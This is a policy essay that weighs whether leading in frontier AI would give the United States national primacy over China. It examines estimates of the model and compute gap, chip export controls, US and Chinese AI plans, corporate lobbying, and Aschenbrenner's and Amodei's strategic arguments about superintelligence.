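# Can Leading in Frontier AI Restore National Power? The AGI Race, Industrial Capacity and Talent

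## The claim that AI leadership brings national power

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and many American officials, executives and writers expect the result to decide which country will have national primacy, or the most economic and military power. In July 2025 the Trump administration titled its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". In *Two Loops* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, predicted that the contest would shape the global balance of power for decades. Critics answer that a country's power comes from factories, energy, minerals, skilled people and the spread of useful technology, and that owning the best model adds much less than proponents think.

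A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, which makes it hard to tell when someone has reached it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Most leading American companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download, alter and run the model.

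In economics, a general-purpose technology is one that raises productivity in many sectors, as electricity did. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, sectors and countries. A country's industrial base is its factories, suppliers, energy, materials and skilled workers.

### From a model to primacy

The claim that AI leadership brings national power is really four claims in a row:

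1. A country leads in frontier models.
2. The lead lasts, or grows.
3. The lead turns into economic output and military strength.
4. That strength makes the country the dominant power.

A chain like this is weaker than it sounds. If each step had, for illustration, a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 24% chance. Believers reply that the steps are not independent, because sufficiently capable AI would itself secure the later ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. It holds that AI systems will eventually take over the work of improving AI, so that progress no longer depends on human researchers and even a small lead grows by itself. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons and industry that no rival could match, gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which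 is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

Colin Kahl, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that there is no single lead in AI. He divides the competition into several contests: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically carry over to the others. Kahl expects each country to lead in some of them, which he calls asymmetric AI bipolarity.

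Other critics accept that America leads but doubt that the lead will last. Alvin Graylin, who spent decades building technology businesses in China, points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. He adds in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the most-used model in Cursor, a popular coding tool, changed almost every month in 2025. The second example is weaker because it shows turnover among companies, and a country can keep its lead while its own companies trade places.

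The largest group of critics, who stress diffusion and the industrial base, question the step from models to economic output and military strength. An economy gains from AI only where firms use it, and an army only where it can field it. Graylin notes that the American military can take more than a year to certify a model for sensitive use, by which time a rival may have something as good. Critics also question the final step, from strength to primacy. A state with nuclear weapons can retaliate even after losing a technological contest, and Graylin expects a devastating response to any AI-enabled first strike on China. Amadori and colleagues also describe an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents agree with the dominance camp about the speed and power of AI but expect humans to lose control of it, so that no country would gain primacy.

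These objections do not all depend on the same forecast. Amadori and colleagues use "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will do much of the work people now do without overturning the economic or military order. People who hold this view generally expect slower progress, and would have to reconsider if AI became far more capable than any human. The objection from the industrial base holds under more forecasts, since even a superintelligence needs machines and materials to make things. Its opponents reply that AI and robots might build the factories and then more robots, which some writers call an industrial explosion. Graylin's point about fast imitation falls between these two, since it would still hold if models improved but not if automated research made gaps widen.

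### Three aims, and two ways to win

American arguments for leading in AI often conflate three aims that call for different policies: keeping a lead that the United States already has, restoring industrial strength that it has lost, and denying China a lead.

Restoring industry differs from keeping the lead because it means rebuilding something that has gone elsewhere, not protecting something that exists. By Graylin's figures, China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots. An excellent model does not by itself bring back a machine-tool supplier. Demand from data centres or cheap automation might, but whether either works is an empirical question. Denial is a purely relative goal, since it succeeds whenever China slows down, even if America gains nothing.

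The main instrument of denial is export controls, government limits on selling technology or materials abroad, but loosening them to spread American technology can also help China catch up. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In Kahl's reading, the administration believed that selling "good enough" chips would earn American companies money and entrench American standards without endangering the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* counters that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Graylin, citing remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, wrote in 2026 that no H200s had yet been sold and that Beijing was requiring Chinese companies to seek approval before buying them.

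"Winning" is also ambiguous. Some people mean reaching AGI first, a race with a finish line, even if that line is poorly defined. Others mean that most of the world runs on American technology at every layer of the AI stack, from minerals and energy through chips and models to devices and applications. Graylin calls this a platform race and says it never ends. A company that built AGI first but kept it for internal use would win by the first definition but might lose badly by the second.

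The record so far on the second meaning is mixed. Graylin reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, and that users have downloaded the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba more than 700 million times. But OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers reach many different models, so its customers are people who shop around on price, and downloads of a free file are weak evidence of how much anyone uses it. An October 2026 study in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

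### How large the American lead is in late 2026

The strongest AI models on sale to the public are American. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 has come from the United States. Estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail range from two to nine months.

Part of the trouble is that "months behind" can mean two things, which the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 distinguishes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A backward-looking gap measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking gap forecasts how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which depends on compute, talent and much else. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, so a model described as eight months behind may need more or less than eight months to catch up.

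The most fully documented estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind. The method comes from the scoring of school examinations. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each test question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

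pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half where capability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, giving equal weight to five fields from cybersecurity to mathematics. It then compared the American and Chinese trends over time. DeepSeek V4 landed close to OpenAI's GPT-5, by then eight months old. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale against 800 for DeepSeek V4, which works out to roughly fourteen times the odds of solving a given task.

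DeepSeek's own figures imply a lag of two months, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. The choice of tests explains the difference. On one public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy, even though CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China. Developers can tune a model to public tests, knowingly or not, and CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results.

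Others have reached similar findings. Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines many benchmarks, shows that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap may have narrowed recently, which an average over several years would be slow to show. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on the same index. This compares open with closed models rather than China with America, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar narrowing in cybersecurity, with leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on extended attacks.

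In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test of front-end coding, the building of what users see on a screen. A week later British and American government testers published a much less favorable assessment, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved full control. The best American models did so on about 20. Kimi K3 had caught up in some kinds of work and not in others, which fits Kahl's picture of several contests.

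Headlines about "parity" usually rest on percentages. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence, using a different ranking, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Such figures cannot be converted into a lead in months. If two models score 97% and 100% on a test, the gap is three points even if the better one could solve much harder problems than the test contains.

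Graylin puts the gap at two to three months but gives no method. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's output. The estimates with a published method cluster between four and eight months. They all compare released models, so they exclude any that laboratories have not released.

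The gap in compute is much wider. In January 2026, Kahl put American companies' share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70% and Chinese companies' share at about 10%. Epoch AI has since used customs records to reach almost the same split, with 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts compute by owner and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggling could account for much of the difference. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, or about 4% of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts worldwide.

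The United States has about seven times China's compute and a lead of perhaps half a year in models. People on both sides of the argument cite these figures. Some argue that even such a large advantage in compute produces only a short lead, while others argue that compute will matter more as AI takes over more of the research.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Policy documents show what governments and companies want, and which of the three aims they have in mind, but not whether a policy will work. Strategic arguments concern what would follow if one country reached superintelligence first, and they are only as good as their premises, which nobody has yet been able to observe. Economic models are mainly useful for judging whether a lead lasts, because their builders have to state the conditions under which a gap becomes self-reinforcing or closes. Only in history are there cases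 where the whole sequence from invention to power is complete, though no earlier technology could do its own research.

The remaining evidence concerns the present. Industrial statistics give each country's starting position, and investment statistics show whether AI investment is going into factories or only into data centres. Wars and cyber operations test AI against opponents who fight back. Adoption studies measure how quickly firms put models to productive use, and data on talent indicate who could build the next models and who could use them. This evidence can refute claims about what AI leadership has brought so far. It can refute claims about AI far more capable than people only by identifying constraints that greater intelligence might not remove, such as the time it takes to build a factory or open a mine.

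## Policy documents: what governments and companies say they want from AI

The American and Chinese governments have published many AI documents, most of them about chips, power grids, research budgets and the use of AI in ordinary industries. Among the main American texts since 2021, only one proposes a national programme to build AGI, and it came from an advisory commission with no money to spend. AI companies bring up AGI with the government much more than the government mentions it in its orders.

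### The 2021 commission and the chip controls

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned in its final report in March 2021 that the United States was not prepared to compete with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article about the industry's lobbying, lists the main proposals as more federal research money, a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The commissioners wanted $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026 and a lead over China of at least two generations in chips. They also proposed an academy to train technologists for government, more green cards for foreign scientists and engineers, and new chip factories in the United States. The proposals, which had no legal force, aimed mostly to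 keep a lead and partly to restore industry.

The United States next sought to deny China advanced chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese plants make such chips unless they had a licence. The department cited weapons development, military modernisation and surveillance as its reasons for the rule, but not AGI.

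To decide which chips were too powerful, the department gave each one a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992 (624 × 8), and its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, the same chip with a slower link. In October 2023 the department closed this gap by dropping the link-speed test and adding a test of processing power per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400.

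Biden's officials kept extending the controls, to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and, in their last week, to most of the world's countries and to the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration cancelled that last rule before companies had to comply with it. It blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and agreed in December to allow sales of the H200. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit.

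Officials' different ideas of what the race was about help explain these swings. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared, senior Biden officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it first lasting dominance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner set out this view in well-known essays in 2024. If that is right, every advanced chip sold to China is a loss. Several of Trump's advisers disagreed. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Under that definition, selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies helps the US by keeping them as customers.

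### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

The November 2024 annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is the only American text with AGI as its stated goal. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. The commission suggested giving leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term government contracts, and giving the supplies they need the Pentagon's highest priority rating, so that suppliers would fill AI orders before others.

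The commissioners' proposal for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which did not itself provide any funding, has two weaknesses. First, it is unclear when the programme would have finished. The commissioners defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, and the second part of that definition is close to superintelligence. Second, they offered little evidence that China had a comparable programme. The original Manhattan Project was a response to fear of a German bomb, whereas an American crash programme for AGI could prompt China to start the programme it was meant to beat.

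### The 2025 Action Plan

The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, begins with a race for "global dominance" in AI, which it compares to the space race. The space race had a finish line, but the plan ties victory in AI to the size of a country's ecosystem. According to the introduction, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits from doing so. This is the platform race Graylin describes, and the plan does not mention AGI.

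*America's AI Action Plan* also concedes much of what critics of the race say. It identifies the bottleneck to AI's full potential as slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models or tools. The White House's online summary of the plan states that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". People who believe that a superior model settles the contest need to explain why the administration most committed to winning it disagrees.

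The plan includes all three aims but doesn't support them equally. Some of its strongest language is about restoring industry, though the measures it proposes for this are among its weakest. AGORA's archived full text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), promises "a new industrial renaissance" in robots, drones and self-driving cars, but provides no new money for these technologies or for chip factories. It recommends investing through existing federal programmes and convening companies and officials to identify supply-chain problems. For chip factories, it directs the office that runs the 2022 CHIPS Act subsidies to seek a better return for taxpayers and remove conditions unrelated to making chips.

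The plan gives more attention to energy. It states that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. Its proposals include faster environmental permits, federal land for data centres and their power plants, and a halt to the early closure of existing power plants. These measures could also help factories, but they are designed around the needs of data centres. The plan's measures on skills likewise concentrate on electricians, heating and cooling technicians and others who build and run AI infrastructure. Unlike the 2021 commission, the plan does not propose ways to attract foreign scientists.

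The administration planned to keep the lead by exporting complete packages of American chips, models and applications to allies. It also sought to keep China from gaining a lead, proposing ways to check where exported chips are and new controls on the components of chip-making machines. The plan, which came five months before the H200 decision, has no rule for when to sell to Chinese customers and when to refuse.

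The AI Action Plan presents itself as a set of policy recommendations. Agencies act on it through orders, budgets and rules, and Trump signed the first three orders on the day of its release, covering data-centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in models the government buys. Companies welcomed the plan, and the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects endorsements, including one from Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who praised the plan's clear mission to win the race. Most of those companies stood to gain from lighter rules and quicker permits regardless of what happened in China.

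### Genesis and the Super Intelligence Force

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is closer to a government programme. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its goal is scientific research, and it does not mention AGI. The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in a single platform on which AI models can propose and test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 research challenges in fields such as advanced manufacturing, critical materials, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. Spending depends on congressional appropriations. Of the American texts, the order gives the most direct account of how AI could help industry, through new materials and processes, though a discovery made in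 a national laboratory can easily end up being manufactured abroad.

In 2026 the emphasis moved to military use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. The directive, signed on 5 June, replaced a Biden memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the directive as putting speed of adoption ahead of governance. An executive order on cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register (2026) the same week as the directive, again gave "global AI dominance" as an aim.

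In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026). The term now covers any AI, because on 29 September Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The Force has no budget or legal authority, and it is not a programme to build superintelligence. There is nothing in the announcement about factories or skilled workers.

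So far the Force has mostly dealt with safety. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the Force adopted a charter with a 120-day limit, ending in February 2027, and commissioned a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), officials discussed no new laws or rules, but one of the Force's leaders is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches and hacks. The Force's work follows a one-page accord that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed in September and that Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign. The accord has no penalties, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press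 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

### China's plans

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then the core AI industry was to be worth more than one trillion yuan, and related industries ten trillion. The plan covered basic research, smart manufacturing, military uses and the recruitment of leading scientists. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from the plan's publication.

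The later texts are about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued an opinion on "AI Plus", a document that guides ministries and provinces. It names six areas for AI: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its best-known target is for the adoption rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some secondary sources give the second date as 2029, but the State Council's text says 2030. The opinion does not define adoption or say how to measure it, which will make the target easier to meet.

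China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (AGI), in Transformer's translation. That phrase doesn't commit the state to a method, date or budget. The Communist Party's October 2025 guidance for the plan was firmer on industry. It called for manufacturing to keep a reasonable share of the economy and for extraordinary measures to end dependence on foreign chips, machine tools and advanced materials.

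| Document | Legal weight | Main aim | AGI | Manufacturing | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commission on AI, 2021 | Advice | Keep the lead | Not the goal | Chip factories | Training and immigration |
| US chip controls, 2022 | Binding | Deny China a lead | No | Restricts China's | Restricts American help |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | Advice | Reach AGI first | Central | Not in the AGI proposal | Not in the AGI proposal |
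| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Recommendations | All three | No | Chips, robots, drones | Skilled trades, AI training |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Executive order | Keep the lead | No | A research field | Research training |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Task force | Keep the lead | In name only | No | No |
| China's AI plan, 2017 | State plan | Lead by 2030 | Not the goal | Smart manufacturing | Training and recruitment |
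| AI Plus, 2025 | Guidance | Diffusion | No | Central | Training |
| Five-Year Plan, 2026 | State plan | Growth, self-reliance | "Explore" | Central | Training and research |

### Is China racing to AGI?

Transformer's article argues that China is not racing to build AGI. "AI Plus", the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the *People's Daily*, the state planning commission has compared AI to general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the internet, whereas many Americans compare it to the atomic bomb. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which any state-led attempt to build AGI at scale would need. The Chinese term for AGI can equally mean "general-purpose AI". Prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach of training ever larger language models. Zhu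 Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

The lack of a national project to pool compute is the strongest evidence here that China is not racing to build AGI, because a government can leave words out of a public plan more easily than it can hide a national computing programme. The absence of AGI from China's "AI Plus" plan is weaker evidence. Trump's Action Plan does not mention AGI either, yet several US companies are openly racing to build it.

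The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI too, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Transformer argues that these companies have a fraction of the money Western laboratories have, and contrasts the $2 billion or so that Zhipu has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. That comparison overstates the gap, because Zhipu is a start-up. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. American companies still spend far more, as their share of the world's compute shows.

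Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that China's preference for diffusion suits a country with strong industry, plentiful sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers. With fewer advanced chips and less capital, Ng adds, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on scale. If Ng is right, China's restraint is partly a result of scarcity, and its government might reconsider if it could buy enough chips, or if American models began to produce weapons or discoveries it could not match. The documents are therefore fair evidence that China's government has had no crash programme for AGI, but weak evidence about what it would do if AI became far more capable than people.

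### How companies used the race

Even if the Chinese state was not racing, many Americans thought it was. A study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a fourth co-author, who presents its findings in *Transformer*, traces much of that belief to companies that wanted something from the US government. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned senators that rules on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

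Defence suppliers cited competition with China when asking for contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, including to support looser copyright rules for training data.

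Companies cited the same danger to argue for more public spending, less regulation, weaker copyright and faster construction. It is unlikely that beating China required everything they already wanted. There were also personal ties between government and industry. Jacob Helberg, who sat on the US-China Commission when it proposed its AGI programme and is now an under secretary of state, has advised Palantir's chief executive.

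These speeches and advertisements do not show that lobbying caused the policies, because it is unclear what officials would have done without it. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, as the companies had urged, but officials could see for themselves that China was modernising its army. Companies also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls and Nvidia wanted looser ones, and each argued that its policy would help beat China. The controls tightened for more than two years despite opposition from Nvidia, the most valuable US chip company.

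Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions that the article credits with shaping Biden's approach. This counts slightly in the article's favour, since its author had no obvious reason to draw attention to those institutions.

The companies benefit from their claim about China, but part of it is true. Chinese companies are trying to match or beat American ones and to build AGI, as their own leaders say. But there is very little evidence for what Altman told officials in 2017, that the Chinese state was running a secret or all-out project to build AGI first.

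### Countries that want "sovereign" AI

Most governments cannot hope to lead in frontier models, and many now speak of AI sovereignty. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge, describes this as not becoming "an economic hostage". It argues that arms-race language harms such countries by presenting their choice as one between two camps, when they actually need to find which foreign chips, models and services they could not replace. Vietnam combines foreign partnerships with a national champion, the technology company FPT, and research on models for its own language. India sells its public digital systems abroad. Britain has chosen AI as a growth industry while signalling that it will enforce competition law less against the dominant technology companies, a combination the essay considers incoherent. These efforts are not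 bids for primacy, but they do limit what the United States can gain from a lead, because a country that can switch suppliers is harder to pressure, and the Action Plan's export programme depends on other countries wanting to build on American technology.

### Intentions and effects

Policy documents are good evidence of what governments want, or want others to think they want, and they can settle some disputes, such as the date of the 90% target. But they cannot show what a policy achieved. The October 2022 rule proves that Washington meant to limit China's compute. China has far less compute than the United States, but American companies also spent much more on data centres, and the rule's text cannot show how much of the gap each cause explains. The 2017 plan also does not account for everything Chinese companies have done since. DeepSeek, for example, whose models alarmed Washington more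 than any state project had, grew out of a hedge fund.

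## Strategic arguments: would the first country to superintelligence dominate?

Governments rarely mention superintelligence in their plans, but the most ambitious argument for racing depends on it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". National primacy requires much less. The United States has been the world's most powerful country for decades without being able to dictate terms to Russia or China. So even if AI cannot give anyone world domination, it might still help a country gain or keep primacy.

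### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in the essay series Situational Awareness. It has five steps:

1. AI will automate research, giving the leading country the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones.
2. These researchers will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robots will build factories, so the leader will also out-produce everyone else.
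3. A lead of one to three years could therefore be decisive in war. If AI improves itself fast enough, a lead of a few months might be.
4. The advantage would probably defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors and swarms of tiny drones would find the rival's submarines and missile launchers, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived.
5. China can catch up by building power stations faster than America and stealing its algorithms, and a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. So the United States must win.

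Aschenbrenner illustrates the third step with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with a technological lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's weapons were relatively modest advances, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

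### Amodei's version, from 2024 to 2026

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made a similar argument with more emphasis on alliances. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its own chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead, which could be temporary, to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than competing. According to Semafor's summary of a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that democracies must outpace autocracies while taking enough care to avoid catastrophe.

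By September, Amodei was putting more weight on care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead and be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. To protect the lead, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

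Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation, though he still opposes a general pause. Laboratories would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give evaluators the kind of access employees have. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

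### What a lead of months is worth

A little arithmetic helps in judging Aschenbrenner's third step. If automated researchers make military technology advance *a* times faster than usual, a lead of *t* years is worth

effective lead = a × t

years of ordinary progress. Compressing a century into a decade means that *a* is 10, and a lead of two or three years then does equal the gap of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War. But the American lead in late 2026 is about half a year, which at that rate is worth five years. To turn half a year into 20 or 30, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times faster than usual.

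Many experts think a tenfold speed-up is plausible, but a fortyfold speed-up is a much stronger claim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

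The coalition also beat Iraq with weapons it had already built in quantity and trained its soldiers to use. A superintelligence might design a better drone in an afternoon, but the drone would still have to be mass-produced. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He writes that turning a brilliant design into a working military capability takes factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions on which people disagree.

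If China is six months behind America, America has about six months to produce and use its new weapons before China can start making the same ones. An industrial explosion would help only if it happened within that time. The argument that the leader would dominate is stronger for cyber weapons, which need no factories, and Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down a rival's forces.

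### Whether a lead would last

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. They also think that moving ahead helps competitors catch up. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret. But the release proved that the approach worked, so competitors knew which approach to pursue, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Chinese companies have also caught up through distillation. Anthropic has documented campaigns by three of them that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

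Some technological leads last. Arbel and Tokson's own counterexamples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades because the work takes enormous capital and know-how that nobody can write down. They say AI is different because its ideas spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. This argument is good for algorithms but weaker for compute, because frontier models run on chips that only those hard-to-copy machines can make.

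Theft could erase a lead faster than imitation could. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop a determined and well-funded state. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a danger, and expected China to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories tightened their security very soon. His argument therefore depends on secure laboratories.

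Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether any threshold gives dominance to the first country to cross it. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with today's AI, but not one that is only a step behind. If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, a leader at level 30 may need its rival to be at level 15, rather than 29, to dominate it.

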